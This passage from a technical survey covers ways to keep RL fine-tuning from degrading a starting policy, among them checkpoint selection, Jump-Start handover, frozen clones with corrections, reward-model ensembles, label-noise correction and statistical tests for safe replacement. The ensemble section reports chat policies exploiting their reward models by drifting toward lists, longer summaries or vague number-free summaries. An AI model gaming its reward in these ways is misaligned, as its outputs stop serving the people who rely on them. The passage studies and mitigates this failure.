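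With Qwen3-4B, repeating the SFT examples over more passes raised the SFT score far above the base model's but lowered the score after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised the SFT score quickly, because short solutions resemble what the model already writes, but those models gained less from RL.

A checkpoint with a lower single-attempt score can have a higher pass@$k$ and leave RL more room to improve it. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the better single-attempt score, 50% against 40%. But with 64 attempts per problem, A solves only half of them and B solves practically all. RL therefore cannot improve A, but if it starts from B, it has correct answers to reward on every problem.

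Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 ranked the checkpoints much more reliably. The table shows the rank correlation with the score after RL, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| What varied between checkpoints | Model | SFT score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
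| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The loss on held-out demonstrations worked about as well as pass@64 when all the checkpoints came from the same dataset, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. It rises when a model overfits, even while the test score is still improving. It isn't comparable between checkpoints trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples.

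Estimating pass@64 takes at least 64 answers per problem, which is a lot of compute but much less than an RL run of up to five days for every candidate. The study compares policies after RL to find which starting point leads to the best final policy. It doesn't test whether RL made any of them worse than its own starting point, and because it reports the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints, its results would not show a late decline.

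### Letting the new policy take over gradually

A good starting policy can still collapse once RL begins. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) compares the worst return during fine-tuning with the starting policy's return, which is the right comparison here. The measure is a little harsh because returns vary by chance, so the worst of many will be below average even if the policy never changes. The starting policies came from offline RL rather than cloning, and every method was tested on simulated walking and running robots.

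One study started with near-optimal policies and tested methods that should have protected them during fine-tuning. One method kept a frozen copy of the old policy and chose between old and new actions by their estimated values. Another used a KL penalty, and a third used an ensemble of ten critics. Every method lost performance in at least one of two environments, and better starting policies lost more. Cautious offline algorithms that simply kept training during fine-tuning mostly avoided the drop but improved slowly.

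Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on an earlier method, Jump-Start RL. The old policy controls the first $h$ steps of each attempt and the new one controls the rest. At first the new policy controls only the last step, where a mistake can do little damage because no later steps depend on it. As long as performance holds up, $h$ shrinks and the new policy controls more of the attempt.

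The original method reduces $h$ when the average of the last few returns beats the previous best, within some tolerance. The best tolerance was small for strong starting policies and large for mediocre ones, and finding it by trial and error risks the failures the method is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues' version, Automatic Jump-Start, removes this setting. It trains a separate network on recorded and new data to predict the combined policy's return, and gives the new policy more steps only when the predicted return improves. It also keeps updating the old policy with a cautious offline algorithm.

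Across nine combinations of robot and dataset, with 15 runs each, Automatic Jump-Start ended up improving about as much as SAC, but its worst-case drop was much smaller and only slightly larger than that of the cautious algorithm alone. On one running robot, the new policy never controlled more than about 100 of the 1,000 steps with a near-optimal start, but it controlled more of them with a mediocre start. However, the handover depends on a learned forecast, and the new policy will take over too soon if that forecast is too optimistic.

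### Freezing the clone and learning a correction

Another approach freezes the clone's weights and trains a small second network to correct its actions. Switching off the correction restores the starting policy exactly, but freezing the clone doesn't by itself prevent performance from falling while the correction is on. In *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a frozen clone with an unrestricted correction improved on the clone in three of six simulated tasks when the clone was a diffusion policy, and did poorly with another kind of clone. The correction starts out random, and random adjustments ruin precise movements, such as inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance. The robot then has few successes to learn from.

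Yuan and colleagues add two restrictions. The action during practice is

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{clone}}+c\,\delta & \text{with probability } p\\ a_{\text{clone}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where each component of the learned correction $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1, $c$ caps its size, and $p$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the early part of training. With both restrictions, the method raised clones of both kinds to near-perfect success when the robot received exact positions of the objects. The comparison was with the clone itself, on up to eight tasks with ten runs each. The methods that changed the clone's own weights generally did badly.

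On a cube-stacking task, caps between 0.03 and 0.1 all led to similar final success, but phasing in the correction too quickly could make training fail completely. Training took between one and ten million simulated steps per task. Dodeja and colleagues' real arm would need more than 30 hours to take a million steps.

### Switching between the clone and the new policy on a real arm

Q2RL, the method Dodeja and colleagues ran on that arm, also keeps the clone frozen. Like IBRL, it switches between the clone's actions and a new policy's. IBRL rates both with one randomly initialised critic, but Q2RL uses two critics and derives the first from the clone.

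The derivation assumes that demonstrators choose actions in proportion to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\alpha$ a fixed scale. Then $Q$ equals $\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ plus a term that is the same for every action. Averaging over the clone's actions fixes that term, which gives

$$\hat Q_{\text{BC}}(s,a)=V(s)+\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)+\alpha H(s)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the entropy of the clone's action distribution, and $V(s)$ is the average result when the clone stays in control, which can be estimated from a short series of trial runs. Q2RL freezes this critic and uses it only to rate the clone's actions. A second critic starts as a copy of the first but keeps learning, and it is used to rate the new policy's actions. The robot takes whichever action has the higher rating.

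Fine-tuning can't erase the high values that the frozen critic gives the clone's actions. But the critic assigns a high value to whatever demonstrators did often, which may reflect habit rather than quality. The scale of its values is also somewhat arbitrary. The team set $\alpha=1$, so an action half as likely as another gets a value 0.69 lower, a large difference if a successful attempt earns only 1. In simulation, using separate critics was essential, but starting the second as a copy of the first made little difference to performance.

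On the real arm, Q2RL multiplied the clone's success rate by 1.4 on peg insertion (to 100%), by 3.75 on pipe assembly and by 2 on sorting parts. With 20 trials per method, a factor of 3.75 means a rise from 4 successes to 15, which is too large to be luck. The comparison is with the clone, but it uses only the best checkpoint of each run. The method took one to two hours of practice per task. It needs a clone whose action probabilities can be computed, and these are hard to compute for the diffusion policies in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

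### Several reward models instead of one

When a chat model exploits its reward model, one remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree, since freezing the starting policy doesn't correct the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

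In the earlier example with three answers, the bad answer C had a true reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 4, while the good answer A scored 1. Suppose four of the five reward models score C at 4 and the fifth scores it correctly at −2. The mean is 2.8, so C still beats A. The minimum is −2, and the mean minus half the variance is −0.08, so A wins under either of these rules. If all five models score C at 4, every rule returns 4 and the ensemble doesn't prevent the error.

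Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in some runs, 25% wrong labels. With best-of-$n$ sampling and up to 12,500 samples, they saw no over-optimisation when they combined several reward models' scores by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. The headline gains for best-of-$n$, up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, are relative to optimising a single reward model, not to the SFT policy.

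In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did compare with the SFT policy, and used human preference labels. Coste and colleagues' five reward models shared the same pretraining and differed only in later random choices. To study what makes disagreement between reward models useful, Eisenstein and colleagues also pretrained five models from scratch, so that some ensembles had members with different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ sampling beat the SFT policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members didn't.

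Those win rates come from a larger reward model, which may share the smaller models' mistakes because it was trained on the same labels. When a separate language model judged the RL-trained policies, the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved further from its starting point. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately were best at preventing this decline, but they did not always prevent it.

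All the reward models shared the remaining failures. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after RL against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was factual accuracy, they became short and lost their numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

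Building a diverse ensemble takes a lot of compute because it requires pretraining several models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts three output layers on one shared network, which gave a gold score similar to that of three separate models with much less compute. But ensemble members that share more of the network should also share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that differed only in their output layers were easier to exploit than ones with small trained additions throughout the network.

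### Correcting wrong labels

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members learned from the labels. Label smoothing allows for wrong labels but assumes the same error rate everywhere, even though people agree on some answers and split on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate a separate error rate for each answer.

Their method works with single answers marked good or bad. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label and $\nu$ the chance of the reverse. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for the labels "good" and "bad", the corrected loss for an answer labelled "good" is

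$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

and the formula for "bad" is its mirror image. With $\mu=\nu=0.2$, an answer labelled "good" contributes $1.33\,\ell_1-0.33\,\ell_0$. A truly good answer gets that label 80% of the time and the opposite one 20% of the time, and the two contributions average out to exactly $\ell_1$, as if the label had been right. The correction becomes unstable when labels are close to random. At error rates of 0.45 the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so small mistakes in the estimated rates have large effects.

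Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest, flipping some answers' labels more often than others'. On one safety dataset, correcting the reward model for this noise raised the share of variation in the true labels that it explained from 65% to 80%. They then trained two chat models by RL with the reward models. On a test of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 with the corrected one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.522 and 0.696.

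These figures compare the correction with naive training. The results table omits the models' scores before RL, so 0.665 and 0.794 could each be a gain or a loss from the starting point. Cleaner labels improved fine-tuning, but the experiment can't show whether they kept it from leaving the models worse than they started.

### How many trials it takes to notice a loss

None of these measures guarantees a better policy, so the starting policy should remain a candidate until a final test compares it with the fine-tuned policy on held-out tasks.

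Such a test needs more trials than most robotics papers report. If the true success rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

trials of each policy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 makes the test succeed 80% of the time when the difference is real.

| Fall in success rate | Trials per policy |
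|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% takes 580 attempts, or nearly ten hours on a robot arm at a minute per attempt. With 20 trials per policy, a test would detect that fall only about 11% of the time, and the success rate would have to drop to about 40% for the test to detect it reliably.

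Testing both policies on the same situations can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to detect a drop in performance. Suppose the old policy succeeds and the new one fails in 12% of situations, and the reverse happens in 2%. The new policy's success rate is then 10 points lower, and about 100 shared situations are enough to detect the drop because the policies have the same outcome in the other 86%. Repeating situations is easy with prompts or in simulation, but harder on a physical robot, where a person has to put every object back in the same place.

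### Replacing the old policy only on evidence

A common practice is to deploy the new policy unless a test shows that it is worse. With 20 trials, this would let through a policy that had fallen from 80% to 70% almost nine times in ten. *Safe policy improvement* reverses the burden of proof. The old policy stays in place until the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the new one is better. With $n$ trials of each policy and measured success rates $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$, the rule at 95% confidence is to switch only if

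$$\hat p_1-\hat p_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)+\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}}\;>\;0$$

Suppose the old policy succeeds in 240 of 300 trials and the new one in 255. The new policy's measured success rate is 5 percentage points higher, but the left-hand side is −0.001, so the old policy stays. With 258 successes, the new policy would replace it. The rule accepts a policy that is no better than the old one at most about 5% of the time, however few the trials. But with few trials, it also often rejects policies that are better. If fine-tuning has truly raised success from 80% to 90%, the new policy would pass about 97% of the time with 300 trials, but only about a quarter of the time with 20.

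When even testing a bad policy is dangerous, one can try to estimate the new policy's success rate from the old policy's recorded attempts. Each attempt is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This works when the policies are similar. Otherwise a few attempts carry nearly all the weight, and $n$ recorded attempts are only as informative as roughly $n/C^\pi$ ordinary trials, where $C^\pi$ is the coverage measure behind the chi-squared penalty, calculated over whole attempts. At the value of 138 from the three-answer example, 300 recorded attempts would be as informative as about two trials. The forecast in Automatic Jump-Start avoids these extreme weights, but it has no confidence bound, so the method can't guarantee that a handover is safe.

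A bound on one task also doesn't rule out forgetting on others. A practical rule is to require evidence that no old skill has dropped by more than a set margin, since requiring every skill to improve would block almost every update. If a skill has an 80% success rate and fine-tuning hasn't changed it, each policy needs about 790 trials for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 5 points. A program can check that many answers from a chat model in minutes, but testing both policies on a robot arm, at a minute per attempt, would take about 26 hours per skill.
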